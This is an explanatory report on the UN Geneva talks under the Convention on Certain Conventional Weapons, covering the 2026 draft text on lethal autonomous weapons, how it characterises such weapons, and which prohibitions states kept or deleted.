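# The draft text on lethal autonomous weapons and the September 2026 deadline in the UN talks in Geneva

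## What the Geneva talks were asked to produce by September 2026

In March 2026 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador chairing United Nations talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), warned that governments were running out of time to agree on rules for them. LAWS are weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without a human operator intervening in those tasks. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, a Reuters report (Le Poidevin, 2026), quoted him on what would happen if states waited: "We will be overtaken by technological developments." His group adopted a non-binding text on 4 September 2026. On 21 November a conference of the states behind the talks gave the group two more years to develop an instrument, and left open whether that instrument will be legally binding.

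The fear of being overtaken had some basis in current wars. Le Poidevin's report mentions AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza, and Iran and the Gulf. It was less clear whether any army had used a fully autonomous weapon. In August 2026, UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls* referred to unconfirmed reports of fully autonomous drones on the battlefield, and ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* noted that neither the UN nor the Red Cross had confirmed such use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and attends the talks as an observer, says in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that such weapons are "already a reality". The difference is probably partly one of definition, since the ICRC counts any weapon that selects targets and applies force to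 them without human intervention, whether or not it uses AI. The trend is less disputed. Mélanie Régimbal, who heads the Geneva branch of the UN disarmament office, said in August that autonomous capabilities were becoming cheaper and easier to build into existing weapons. Once armies have bought and trained with these weapons, governments have more to give up by accepting limits.

### The convention and the expert group

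The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty adopted in October 1980 and in force since 1983. Its purpose, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, is to ban or restrict weapons that cause unjustifiable suffering to combatants or harm civilians indiscriminately. The main treaty contains only general provisions, such as how a state joins and how the parties (the states that have joined) can add new rules. The bans and restrictions are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind after a war.

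A protocol legally binds only the states that accept it. In July 2023, 119 of the CCW's 126 parties had accepted the protocol on undetectable fragments, and 97 had accepted the one on unexploded munitions. The convention now has 128 parties, and any of them may propose a new protocol on a type of weapon that the existing five don't cover. This is how a restriction on LAWS could become law within the CCW.

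Supporters of a LAWS protocol often cite the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. The parties adopted it in 1995, before anyone had used the weapon according to UNODA, or before its use became widespread according to the ICRC. The precedent shows that the CCW can act early, but the two cases are less alike than they look. A blinding laser is a single kind of device with a single purpose, whereas autonomy is a capability that engineers can add to a drone, ship or gun turret that an army already owns.

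A Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group) handles the work on LAWS. Every party may take part, through delegates who speak for their governments. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists non-party states, international organisations and non-governmental organisations among those who may also attend. The group cannot make law. It works under a mandate, a decision of the parties that sets its task and timetable, and it reports back to them. The parties meet every year, and normally every five years they hold a larger Review Conference, which looks at how the whole convention is working and can set new mandates.

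### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict whatever the technology, so it has always covered LAWS. According to an ICRC fact sheet (2023), the CCW applies two general rules of IHL to particular weapons: the bans on indiscriminate weapons and on weapons of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering. States must observe both rules for all other weapons too.

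IHL also has three rules about how to carry out an attack, and the Geneva drafts refer to them repeatedly.

- **Distinction** obliges attackers to tell combatants and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. A gunner may fire at a tank but not at the school bus behind it.
- **Proportionality** concerns civilian harm that the attacker foresees without intending it. The rule forbids an attack if that harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage the attacker expects. Bringing down a block of flats full of families to kill one sniper on the roof would break it.
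- **Precautions** are the steps an attacker must take, where feasible, to check the target and spare civilians, including calling off an attack when the facts change. A commander who can destroy a bridge just as well at night, when nobody is crossing, should not do it at rush hour.

Autonomy makes these rules harder to apply because time passes between the human decision and the strike. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, gave examples at the August 2026 briefing that UN Geneva reported: a combatant may surrender or be wounded, after which the law protects them from attack, or civilians may walk into the area where the weapon is operating. A soldier who sees raised hands can hold fire, but an autonomous weapon relies on the judgement of whoever activated it, which may be out of date by the time the weapon strikes.

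States agree that IHL applies to LAWS but disagree about whether it is enough. Russia and the United States, among others, oppose new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient. In September 2026, according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia told the other parties that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, that LAWS could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should decide for itself how to keep human control. The ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President* of October 2023 argues that without a specific agreement, states can hold different views about how the general rules apply to these weapons. Russia's position lends this some support, since it would leave the form of human control to each state. But a treaty with vague wording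 could leave the same room for interpretation.

### From the first meetings to a mandate

The CCW parties took up the subject in 2013, when they told their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts. Informal meetings were held in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The Fifth Review Conference then set up the expert group, which first met in November 2017 and recorded at that session that IHL applies fully to all weapons systems, including any future LAWS.

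By 2018, states had four proposals for dealing with these weapons, according to Digital Watch's year-by-year summary: a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, further discussion of human-machine interaction and existing law, and no new legal measures. The expert group did not choose among them. Instead, it drew up a list of guiding principles and added one on human-machine interaction in 2019, and the parties endorsed all eleven that November. Among them are that IHL continues to apply and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. The expert group had adopted the principles to guide its own work, but the campaign group Article 36 (2019) observed that France and Germany were soon presenting them in a separate alliance of states under the heading of a political declaration. States had thus begun to argue over the status of a Geneva text soon after agreeing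 on its wording.

The talks then stalled. The group's 2020 round ended in April 2021 without a substantive report, and later that year the delegations could not agree on how to record their discussions. The group issued a brief report in 2022. In its more substantial 2023 report, it said that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, should train operators, and must not deploy a system that cannot comply with international law. After that report, the parties met in Geneva from 15 to 17 November 2023 and wrote the mandate that governed the next three years.

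### The mandate phrase by phrase

The CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) reproduces the decision in full. The parties asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument" and for "other possible measures" on LAWS. The group was to "consider and formulate" both "by consensus" and to leave open what kind of instrument might contain the elements ("without prejudging its nature"). Each of these phrases was a compromise.

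Diplomats use "instrument" for almost any formal document that states agree on, from a treaty to a declaration. A "set of elements" is less than an instrument. It consists of substantive paragraphs that could later go into one. The chair's working draft, known as the rolling text, gives an idea of what these look like. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has five parts: a working description of LAWS, a restatement of the law that applies, a list of prohibitions and requirements for use, a list of steps to take before and after deployment (such as legal reviews and realistic testing), and provisions on responsibility. Unlike a treaty, it has no provisions on signature, ratification or entry into force.

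The parties also told the group only to "consider and formulate", not to negotiate. When they discussed the result in September 2026, Austria argued that another "deliberative mandate" would not resolve the remaining issues, and that the next mandate should be to negotiate a protocol.

The phrase "without prejudging its nature" let opponents and supporters of a treaty work on the same paragraphs, because neither side conceded anything by doing so. The rest of the mandate also leaves the form of the outcome open. The group had to take into account the example of the existing protocols, all of which are binding, and also "other options", which could include a political declaration or a compilation of existing law. The drafters therefore had to choose between "must", "shall" and "should" without knowing whether they were writing law. The December 2025 version uses all three. States "shall" refrain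 from acquiring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL, "should" ensure human judgement and control through a list of measures, and "must" ensure that individuals are accountable.

Both the elements and the report that would contain them required consensus, so one party's formal objection could block either.

The parties did not define "other possible measures", the vaguest phrase in the mandate. It could include steps that need no instrument, such as the voluntary exchange of practices on legal reviews, which the December 2025 version encourages. The distinction between elements and measures made little difference in practice, because the rolling text combined them and in den Bosch presented them to the parties as a single outcome.

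The group had ten days of formal meetings a year for all this, or thirty days in total, supplemented by informal consultations.

### What a non-binding text commits a state to

A state that joins consensus on a non-binding text takes on no new legal duty. It has nothing to ratify, and no court can find it in breach of the text itself. For example, under one measure in the December 2025 version, states should ensure that LAWS can be deactivated in time or carry a mechanism such as self-destruction. A government that agreed to this and then fielded a weapon with neither would not, for that reason alone, have broken international law.

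The state would still have to obey the law that already bound it. If the same weapon could not be directed at a specific military target, using it would breach international humanitarian law, regardless of the Geneva talks. Much of the draft text restates such duties, which bind a state even if the text itself is non-binding.

Türkiye set out this reading on the last day of the September 2026 session, according to a United Nations speech-recognition transcript. It was ready to join consensus on the understanding that the elements neither created new obligations nor expanded existing ones. It read "must" throughout the text as reflecting duties a state already had, and only to the extent that the particular state had them. Those duties vary because states have not all joined the same treaties. Türkiye, for example, is not a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty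 that contains detailed rules on attacks and requires legal reviews of new weapons. Türkiye added that agreeing to the text did not mean accepting its formulations as settled customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed.

This care makes sense because non-binding texts can have effects. Governments can quote agreed wording to a state that ignores it and ask for an explanation. Lawyers can cite the wording as evidence of how states understand their existing duties. Negotiators can also use it as the first draft of a binding agreement. Türkiye objected to that in advance, saying the group's work should not serve as a step towards a legally binding instrument. Austria wanted the same paragraphs to become the basis for negotiating a protocol. Both countries could join the consensus because the text left open whether it would lead to a binding agreement.

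### Three dates in 2026

In the 2023 mandate, the parties said that the group should finish as soon as possible, preferably before the end of 2025, and that it had to report to the Seventh Review Conference. They did not set a September deadline. The group used the extra year, and the parties set the dates of its last session, 31 August to 4 September 2026, at a one-day meeting on 12 November 2025. Three regional groupings had each reported that they could not find a candidate to chair that meeting, and Uganda's Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero took the post on the understanding that the parties would make only administrative and procedural decisions. The September deadline was, in effect, the last day of meetings the parties had scheduled before the report was due. They expected the group to produce a report containing a set of elements by then.

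The Review Conference was a separate event with different powers. It was planned for 16 to 20 November 2026 and ran a day longer. There the parties could decide what to do with the group's report and, if they all agreed, open negotiations on a binding protocol. They did not open negotiations, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia.

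The third date came from outside the CCW. In a policy paper of July 2023, the New Agenda for Peace, UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended that states conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026, as UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* records. The instrument would prohibit LAWS that function without human control or oversight and that cannot comply with IHL. Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, repeated the target in a joint appeal that October. Human Rights Watch (2023) described the appeal as directed at all 193 UN member states, many more than are party to the CCW. The mandate that the CCW parties wrote a month later did not include the target and required far less.

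Guterres restated the 2026 target in May 2025. On 25 August 2026, six days before the expert group's last session, he and Spoljaric renewed their appeal. By then a treaty within the year was hardly possible, and the ICRC and UN statement sets no end date. It says that negotiations "must begin now" and calls the November conference the clearest path to them. In den Bosch had already said in March that the Secretary-General's deadline would realistically be missed and that it was outside the remit of the Geneva talks. The expert group had authority to draft material for an instrument but not to conclude a treaty.

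## How the text describes a lethal autonomous weapon

The group's draft text begins by describing the weapons it covers. Every later paragraph, whether on prohibitions, human control or testing, applies only to systems that fit this description, so a few words in it can exclude a whole class of weapons. The description does not itself prohibit any weapons. Delegates call it a "characterisation" because "definition" would suggest that they had already settled the legal scope of a future instrument.

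The description appears in Box I of the GGE on LAWS rolling text of 18 December 2025 and in paragraph 25 of the final report. Both versions have an opening sentence followed by three sub-paragraphs. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, quotes the adopted opening sentence in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The wording changed between the two versions as follows.

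| Part of the description | 18 December 2025 | 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system consists of | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components | A combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" |
| What it does | It "can identify, select, and engage a target" | It "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
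| The human role | No intervention by a human operator "in the execution of these tasks" | No intervention "by a human being operating the system" |
| Death | Not in the opening sentence; non-lethal use does not take a system out | In the opening sentence: engaging "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Targets that people have set | Setting the parameters of a target does not take a system out | The same for potential targets and their characteristics, but determining a specific target or "specific group of targets" does take it out |
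| Later changes | Open to modification and to the exclusion of some types of system | Still without prejudice to future understandings |

### Identify, select and engage

A system fits the description only if it can identify, select and engage a target, so each function on the list narrows the description. To engage a target is to attack it. The draft that delegates discussed in September 2025 listed only "select and engage". Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*, reported for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will that a few delegations insisted on restoring "identify", and that delegations meant different things by it. Some meant recognising an object that matches a target profile, while others meant drawing up the profile. The ICRC warned that the second meaning would exclude many autonomous weapons, because they cannot draw up their own target profiles.

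The December text kept "identify" and dealt with the problem in sub-paragraph A, under which a system would still count if an operator set the parameters of the target. According to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Norway said on 31 August 2026 that accepting the extra function had been a big concession, but one it could live with because of that sub-paragraph. South Africa wanted to write "positively identify", to add some certainty about targets. Norway agreed with the sentiment but pointed out that the change would exclude weapons that cannot identify their targets with confidence, which are more worrying than those that can. Reliability makes sense as a rule for these weapons, but not as part of their description.

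"Select" is also unclear. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) found no authoritative account of what selecting a target involves. Suppose an operator tells a weapon to find a certain kind of enemy vehicle, and it finds one. If selection includes the operator's choice of category, the weapon did not select the target alone, and "without intervention" becomes hard to apply. If selection is only the weapon's final step, the description leaves out a large human contribution. Sari suggests putting less weight on the verbs and more on which tasks the operator and the system each perform.

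The phrase about the human role is slightly looser than before because it no longer ties the missing intervention to the three tasks. This probably matters little. France told the group in August that it understood the description to cover systems that, once activated, pick out and attack targets without human intervention. France considers a system outside the description if a person does the targeting and the machine automates only another part of the attack.

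### The place of the word "lethal"

The group's mandate concerns *lethal* autonomous weapons, and for a decade states disagreed about whether the word "lethal" was needed. Varella lists China, India, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States among those that insisted on it. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Norway, Switzerland and many others thought it unnecessary, because IHL does not classify weapons by whether they kill, and because death is an effect of using a weapon rather than a property of the weapon. In September 2025 the chair, Robert in den Bosch, tried explaining "lethal" as the capacity to cause death to a person. He then dropped the explanation and kept only the statement that non-lethal use does not exclude a system from the description. The December text does the same.

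This did not satisfy Russia, which argued in August 2026 that the opening sentence also covered attacks that damaged only infrastructure. Russia said this went beyond the mandate and proposed adding "causing death to a person". The United States, India and Israel preferred "with lethal force", and India offered to give up sub-paragraph (b), on non-lethal use, in return. Norway objected to requiring a death, because nobody could then tell whether a weapon was a LAWS until someone had fired it and seen the result.

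The opening sentence now mentions death, as some states wanted, but only after the words "is capable of". Before the group adopted the paragraph on 4 September, in den Bosch read a set of understandings into the record. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that "is capable of" governs everything that follows, including the manner of engagement. A system must therefore be able to kill, but it need not do so on a given occasion. He added that the opening sentence and sub-paragraph (b) form a single package. His next sentence is garbled in the transcript, but he seems to have said that the description covers any system with this capability whenever someone uses it, whatever the effects. It would therefore still cover a LAWS used to destroy an unmanned radar station.

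On this understanding, the new condition excludes only the few weapons that cannot kill, such as a device that only throws nets over small drones. Without the chair's explanation, a government could argue that "results in loss of life" describes what a weapon does in practice, which would exclude far more.

### Capability instead of purpose

The December text used the verb "can", which already described a capability. Israel and India wanted to replace it with "designed to", and China wanted to add that LAWS are designed to kill people. Israel argued that definitions of weapons usually rest on design because design reflects intended use, and that states had already agreed on such language in the CCW's protocols. India acknowledged that the phrase "primarily designed to" in the protocol on incendiary weapons had led to disputes, but thought "designed to" alone would avoid them. In den Bosch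 was unenthusiastic and said he did not consider that protocol the CCW's best piece of drafting.

Norway and Switzerland objected to a test of whether a weapon was "designed to kill people". Norway said that most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect, which soldiers can use for different ends, and that a designer's intention is hard to prove. It also thought the test would limit LAWS to anti-personnel weapons. Switzerland said that the test would draw attention away from what a system can do. For instance, a manufacturer could present a drone as an anti-vehicle weapon even though it will reliably kill whoever is inside the vehicle, and that description might decide whether the drone met the definition.

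In his statement of 4 September, the chair said that the characterisation does not depend on a system's primary function or the purpose for which it was designed, and that the group had considered proposals to use those criteria but had not adopted them. A state that later argues for a purpose test will have to explain why the group did not adopt one.

A capability test is also difficult to apply, especially to weapons that run on software. A drone may leave the factory with a search-and-attack mode that the buyer then switches off, or may gain one in an update. Paragraph 25 leaves open whether an army "has" that capability before anyone turns it on.

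### A "specific group of targets"

Under sub-paragraph (a), a system fits the description even if a person has determined "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". It does not fit if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets. The sentence making this exclusion was added after December.

Brazil understood the exclusion as a way to keep out fire-and-forget weapons, which guide themselves after a crew launches them at a chosen target. The wording resembles that of a 2023 US Department of Defense directive, cited by Sari, which classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Norway called the draft with the new sentence a marked step back. It argued that a weapon with a very long running time or a wide area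 of operation raises concerns about human control even if an operator chose the target.

Pakistan saw a deeper problem, which is that armed forces usually define a group by its characteristics. If "all the tanks in this valley" counts as a specific group, the exclusion sentence cancels the inclusion sentence, and the description covers very little. Pakistan's test case was a munition that is sent against a category of objects, over a wide area and for a long time, and that chooses its own engagements. The talks are meant to address such weapons, so the text needs to cover them.

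The ICRC proposed "group of specific targets" instead, so that each object in the group had to be specific, and Austria, Brazil, Norway and Switzerland agreed. Russia would not accept that word order. In den Bosch had also avoided it because he thought it would turn every member of the group into an individual target and make the word "group" superfluous. On 4 September he kept the existing word order and recorded that a specific group is one that the personnel "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. If the system decides what to attack within a category or class of targets, the inclusion sentence applies and the system remains a LAWS.

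The chair's explanation is close to what Pakistan had asked to have on the record, and the United Nations transcript shows no objection when the chair invited comments. But the explanation was only spoken, so a government that finds it inconvenient could reply that it agreed only to the paragraph.

The exclusion also applies a different test from the rest of the paragraph. It depends on what people do with a system on a particular occasion, not on what the system can do, so the same munition may be a LAWS in one attack and not in the next. This is workable for rules on use but awkward for testing or legal review before an army buys the weapon, because nobody has chosen any targets yet. A cautious government would presumably treat every system that can choose its own targets as covered.

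### Four illustrations

Four invented cases illustrate how the wording applies.

Suppose a crew sends a munition over enemy territory to circle for two hours and dive on any air-defence radar it detects. The crew does not know whether there is a radar there. It has set the characteristics of the target and left the selection to the munition, so the munition is a LAWS under the inclusion sentence. This holds even though the munition targets equipment, because it can kill the people operating the radar. The answer is less obvious when the crew knows more, for example that a battery with three radars has moved into the area. If the crew programs the munition to recognise only the signals of those three radars, they look like a specific group. If the munition recognises only the model, and the crew merely believes that no other battery is nearby, the munition is searching for a category even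 though the crew has one formation in mind.

In the next case, a missile crew watches six armoured vehicles on a road and fires a missile that will select one of them. This is almost the chair's own example of a formation that the personnel identified, so the words "specific group of targets" put the missile outside the description. The missile still selects which vehicle to hit, but people fixed the group it selects from. A fire-and-forget missile arrives quickly, while the crew still has a fair idea of the situation, but Brazil pointed out that a loitering munition, which circles while it waits for its target, could be searching for hours or even days after conditions had changed. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if the personnel also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". The understanding that the chair recorded has no such condition, so a weapon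 that followed the same six vehicles into a crowded town the next morning would seem to stay outside the description.

A ship's automatic defence gun is harder to classify. Once an officer switches it on, its radar and computer find, track and shoot at whatever approaches fast enough to be a threat. The American Phalanx, a gun of this kind that Sari describes, entered service in 1980 and needs no operator input during an engagement. Nobody selects the incoming missile beforehand, so the exclusion sentence does not exclude the gun. Its classification depends on the phrases "is capable of" and "loss of life". The gun mostly shoots at missiles, but if it can also shoot down a crewed aircraft, it can kill, and its primary function is irrelevant. It then appears to be a LAWS even with an officer standing by to stop it, because it is capable of firing without one. But if the gun's software prevents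 it from firing at anything resembling a crewed aircraft, the paragraph does not settle whether "capable" refers to the gun itself or to the gun as programmed. Norway noted that some delegations wanted to keep automatic defence guns out of the definition, but it saw no harm in including them, since they raise no particular concerns about human control.

Finally, a pilot steers a drone by video link towards a truck and marks it on the screen. Jamming cuts the link, and the drone flies the last few hundred metres by itself. The exclusion sentence applies because the person carrying out the attack determined the specific target. The opening sentence leads to the same result, because the machine only finished an attack on a target that a human had identified and selected. The case is less clear if the drone loses sight of the truck behind a building and its software searches for a truck again.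 If it can choose a different truck, it can identify, select and engage a target without the pilot. The pilot did determine a specific target, but not the one the drone hits. The exclusion covers the specific target "to be engaged by the system", which a government could read as either the target the pilot intended or the one the drone attacked.

### Agreed words and disputed meanings

Sari considers paragraph 25 a mixed success because its description is detailed but leaves open key questions that are likely to return in any negotiations. Sari's main example in EJIL: Talk! is the change from "functionally integrated" to "operating together". Sari reads the older wording as including a component in the weapon system only if the weapon could not work without it. That excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without the data. Components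 can "operate together" much more loosely. In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, one sensor may spot the target today and another tomorrow, so nobody can say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon. Equipment that is not itself a weapon might then need the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons.

States had disagreed about how much this phrase should cover. Russia wanted the description to cover systems whose parts are in separate places. Israel feared that it would include outside sources of information that are not really part of a weapon, and India worried about civilian research on components that have mostly peaceful uses. In den Bosch said that the new formula had the same meaning as the old one but avoided terms that delegations might understand differently. That is a reasonable approach for a chair, but it rather supports Sari's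 point, because the delegations replaced the disputed term without settling the dispute.

The adopted sentence requires the combination as a whole to be capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, which a sensor alone cannot do. Sari's literal reading may therefore go too far in suggesting that a sensor could fall within the description merely because it can contribute to an attack. The United States had asked for wording that would make this requirement explicit. On either reading, it remains uncertain where a changing network begins and ends.

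Supporters of a working description reply that these questions don't have to be settled yet. Pakistan argued that no CCW instrument began with a perfect description of its subject, and that negotiation and practice refine such texts. Norway also found the relation between the inclusion and exclusion sentences unclear, but was content to call it constructive ambiguity. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), issued just before the last session, called the draft paragraph "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it. The ICRC gave this endorsement before the reference to loss of life was added to the opening sentence.

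The argument is persuasive while the text is non-binding and sub-paragraph (c) keeps the description open. By August 2026, (c) allowed for including further types of system as well as excluding some. But in den Bosch told the parties in September that the characterisation should also "withstand the test of time", according to the United Nations transcript. Austria had warned a year earlier that a poor definition, adopted for the sake of consensus, could damage the discussion for decades. Norway, which accepted the compromise, thought that narrowing a broad description later would be easier than widening a narrow one. If that is right, the vague phrases in paragraph 25 are a smaller worry than the added conditions. Negotiators can clarify "operating together" as they go, but within the CCW they could remove "loss of life" or the exclusion sentence only with the consent of the states that insisted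 on them.

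## What the text prohibits and what it leaves out

A weapon that fits the description of a LAWS may still be lawful. Many states favour a "two-tier approach", which Reuters described in March 2026 as banning LAWS that do not comply with existing international law and regulating the others. Under this approach, for instance, an army could not send over farmland a drone that cannot tell a tank from a tractor. It could use a munition that reliably recognises one model of radar, but with limits such as where the munition flies and for how long.

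Few delegations object to this structure. On 3 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, Switzerland said it would judge the draft report partly by whether it kept clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulation of others. The United States used the same test and thought the draft did well. The disagreement is about which systems to prohibit. States that consider existing law sufficient can accept prohibitions that repeat it. The ICRC and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots also want to ban some weapons that armies may lawfully use today, especially those that target people.

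### The general rules

Box II of the GGE on LAWS rolling text of December 2025 contains five general statements about international humanitarian law (IHL). Under the first four, parties to a conflict do not have an unlimited choice of weapons; IHL governs all weapons, including future ones; its obligations fall on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, not on machines; and it applies fully to the development and use of LAWS. Under the fifth, a version of the Martens clause from the 1899 Hague peace conference, civilians and combatants keep the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case.

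The draft's prohibitions restate existing law. They are useful mainly because they rule out certain excuses, such as the claim that nobody broke the law because a machine chose the target.

In the draft of 3 September the five statements were paragraphs 26 to 30, and only paragraph 27 caused an argument. In den Bosch had cut the words saying that IHL applies "regardless of the technology used". According to a United Nations transcript, the United States had objected that some rules do depend on the technology, such as the CCW's own rules on mines and incendiary weapons. Russia wanted the words back, reading them to mean that IHL applies to every weapon, even if the way it applies differs. The United States was talking about particular rules and Russia about IHL as a whole, and neither suggested that LAWS were outside the law.

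States disagreed more substantially about which law LAWS must comply with. The December text says armies may use them only in accordance with IHL. In September, according to a United Nations transcript, Bangladesh and Panama supported the broader "international law, in particular IHL", because human rights law and other rules can also apply during a war. Israel feared that this would bring in obligations from other bodies of law. The United Kingdom offered "the rules of international law applicable in armed conflict", which is close to the preamble of the CCW, and in den Bosch based his next draft on the preamble. States disagree about how far human rights law applies in armed conflict, and both sides could accept that phrase because it leaves the question open.

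### The prohibitions on use

In the December text, Box III begins by prohibiting the use "in all circumstances" of LAWS that are of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, that are inherently indiscriminate, or that are "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL". Paragraph 31 of the 3 September draft contained the same prohibition.

This adds nothing to existing law, and it would probably prohibit few weapons. The rule on unnecessary suffering concerns the injury a weapon causes, and a bullet causes the same injury whether a soldier or a computer aimed it. A weapon is inherently indiscriminate only if, in every setting, users could not direct it at a military target or could not contain its effects. Even the drone that confuses tanks with tractors might not meet that definition, because an army could release it over a desert where the only vehicles are enemy tanks. The final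 phrase is circular because it prohibits the use of weapons that cannot be used lawfully.

The next prohibition, which covers the drone over farmland, forbids the use of LAWS "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires in the circumstances. Whether a use is prohibited therefore depends on the place, the time and what else is there, as well as on the weapon. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC singled out this paragraph as one that states had to keep. The ICRC considers that the paragraph, together with a requirement that systems be predictable and reliable, puts into practice the existing bans on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

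Additional Protocol I already treats an attack as indiscriminate if the attacker uses a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires. The draft adds the word "anticipated", although existing law arguably implies it, because an attacker cannot judge proportionality without some idea of what the weapon will do. Switzerland made this point on 3 September when it asked how an army could assess collateral damage from a system whose effects it could not predict. Singapore reminded the group that the legal standard is based on expected effects and does not require perfect prediction.

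The prohibition is therefore best understood as an existing rule in a more usable form. If nobody can say what a munition will do when it searches for three days and the front line moves, a military lawyer can cite a specific paragraph. That may be why the prohibition met more resistance than the others. The United States said it had long-standing technical concerns about this paragraph and the one on civilians, and that both overlapped with neighbouring paragraphs.

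Russia wanted to add a passage from the expert group's 2019 report to the same paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, the passage would have required states to consider the risk of civilian casualties when designing, testing and deploying LAWS and, as appropriate, other risks such as losing control of a system or terrorists acquiring it. The group had agreed to that wording before. But a duty to consider risks is much weaker than a duty to call off an attack, and putting both in one paragraph could have made the prohibition less clear.

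Finally, the December text prohibits making civilians or civilian objects the object of an attack by LAWS. This is the rule of distinction, which already binds every army. It has little to do with the particular danger of autonomy, because it covers attackers who deliberately target civilians. If a commander sends a munition against tanks and it hits a school bus, the commander has not made the children the object of the attack, so any breach would probably lie in poor precautions or in the use of a weapon with unpredictable effects. The debate on this prohibition was mostly about drafting. According to a United Nations transcript, for example, the United Kingdom supported an American proposal to move the words "as such" so that the sentence better reflected how the law protects civilians.

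### "Is prohibited", "must", "shall" and "should"

In a treaty, "shall" creates a duty. A non-binding text cannot create duties, so it uses "is prohibited" and "must" to restate duties that states already have, and "should" to make recommendations. Drafters have more freedom with "should" because a recommendation does not have to match existing law. Switzerland made this point about the paragraph on testing and understanding LAWS, arguing that the group could include measures that went beyond IHL because the verb was "should".

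Russia objected to "it is prohibited" and proposed saying that the weapons in paragraph 31 "must not be used". It said the change was purely stylistic, to suit a report by experts, and in den Bosch agreed that the meaning would stay much the same. Norway thought so too, but wanted to keep the prohibition because the group had been asked for elements of a future instrument and a clear prohibition was one. Austria, Cuba, Panama, Peru and Switzerland also wanted to keep it, and several of them pointed to the CCW's preamble or title, which use the language of prohibition. In den Bosch then stopped the discussion because he feared it would lead to 41 statements.

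Russia seems to have got its way. On 4 September, shortly before the group adopted the report, Türkiye listed paragraphs 31 and 32 among the "formulations expressed as must", according to a United Nations transcript. Türkiye also referred to the paragraph on legal reviews as paragraph 37. It had been paragraph 38 the day before, so the group had apparently cut or merged another of the paragraphs before it overnight, possibly one of the prohibitions. In den Bosch nevertheless told the parties the following week that the adopted elements included prohibitions, according to another United Nations transcript.

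The difference matters more to lawyers and negotiators than to soldiers, who would behave the same way if they obeyed either version. "It is prohibited" reads as law for everyone, while Türkiye could argue that each "must" binds a state only to the extent of that state's own obligations. If negotiations on a protocol ever begin, supporters of a ban will have to argue again for the word "prohibited", which had been in the draft for months.

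### The deleted paragraph on making and transferring weapons

The text lost a paragraph because of the choice of verb. In the December version, that paragraph said states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring any LAWS that an army could not lawfully use. It let a state keep the minimum number of these weapons needed for training and for developing countermeasures, but required the state to destroy them afterwards. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions contains a similar exception.

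By September this rule was paragraph 34 and had gone through many versions. Australia could accept it if a future negotiation worked out the details, including exceptions for countermeasures. Ukraine asked what kind of rule it was, and said it should use the wording of treaties on weapons of mass destruction if it was meant to resemble their "never under any circumstances" obligations. Otherwise, Ukraine said, the group was creating a new standard and needed to settle its scope.

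In den Bosch removed the paragraph from the draft of 3 September, explaining that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty. He thought that changing it to "should" would turn the rule into a recommendation and risk weakening obligations that states already had. He left the matter to possible future negotiations.

His dilemma is real, although he didn't mention "must", the verb the text uses elsewhere for existing duties. It would have been hard to use here because IHL mostly regulates how armies use weapons. Bans on making and stockpiling them usually come from treaties on particular weapons, such as chemical weapons or cluster munitions. Even the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers bans using and transferring them but not making them. A state could therefore have replied that no general duty existed for "must" to restate. This prohibition probably went further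 beyond existing law than any other in Box III, which helps to explain why it was the hardest to word.

Austria regretted the deletion and called the remaining text a minimum basis for moving forward. Brazil regretted it too, but expected later work to solve the problem. Belgium, Chile, Germany, Ireland and New Zealand made similar statements, and Cuba said that the paragraph had had majority support in the room. Germany put on record that it still considered these issues an integral part of any future negotiations. Ireland could accept the deletion because it did not regard the elements as exhaustive. A speaker from Nottingham University suggested at least adding that states "should refrain" from making or transferring the prohibited weapons, a solution that in den Bosch had rejected.

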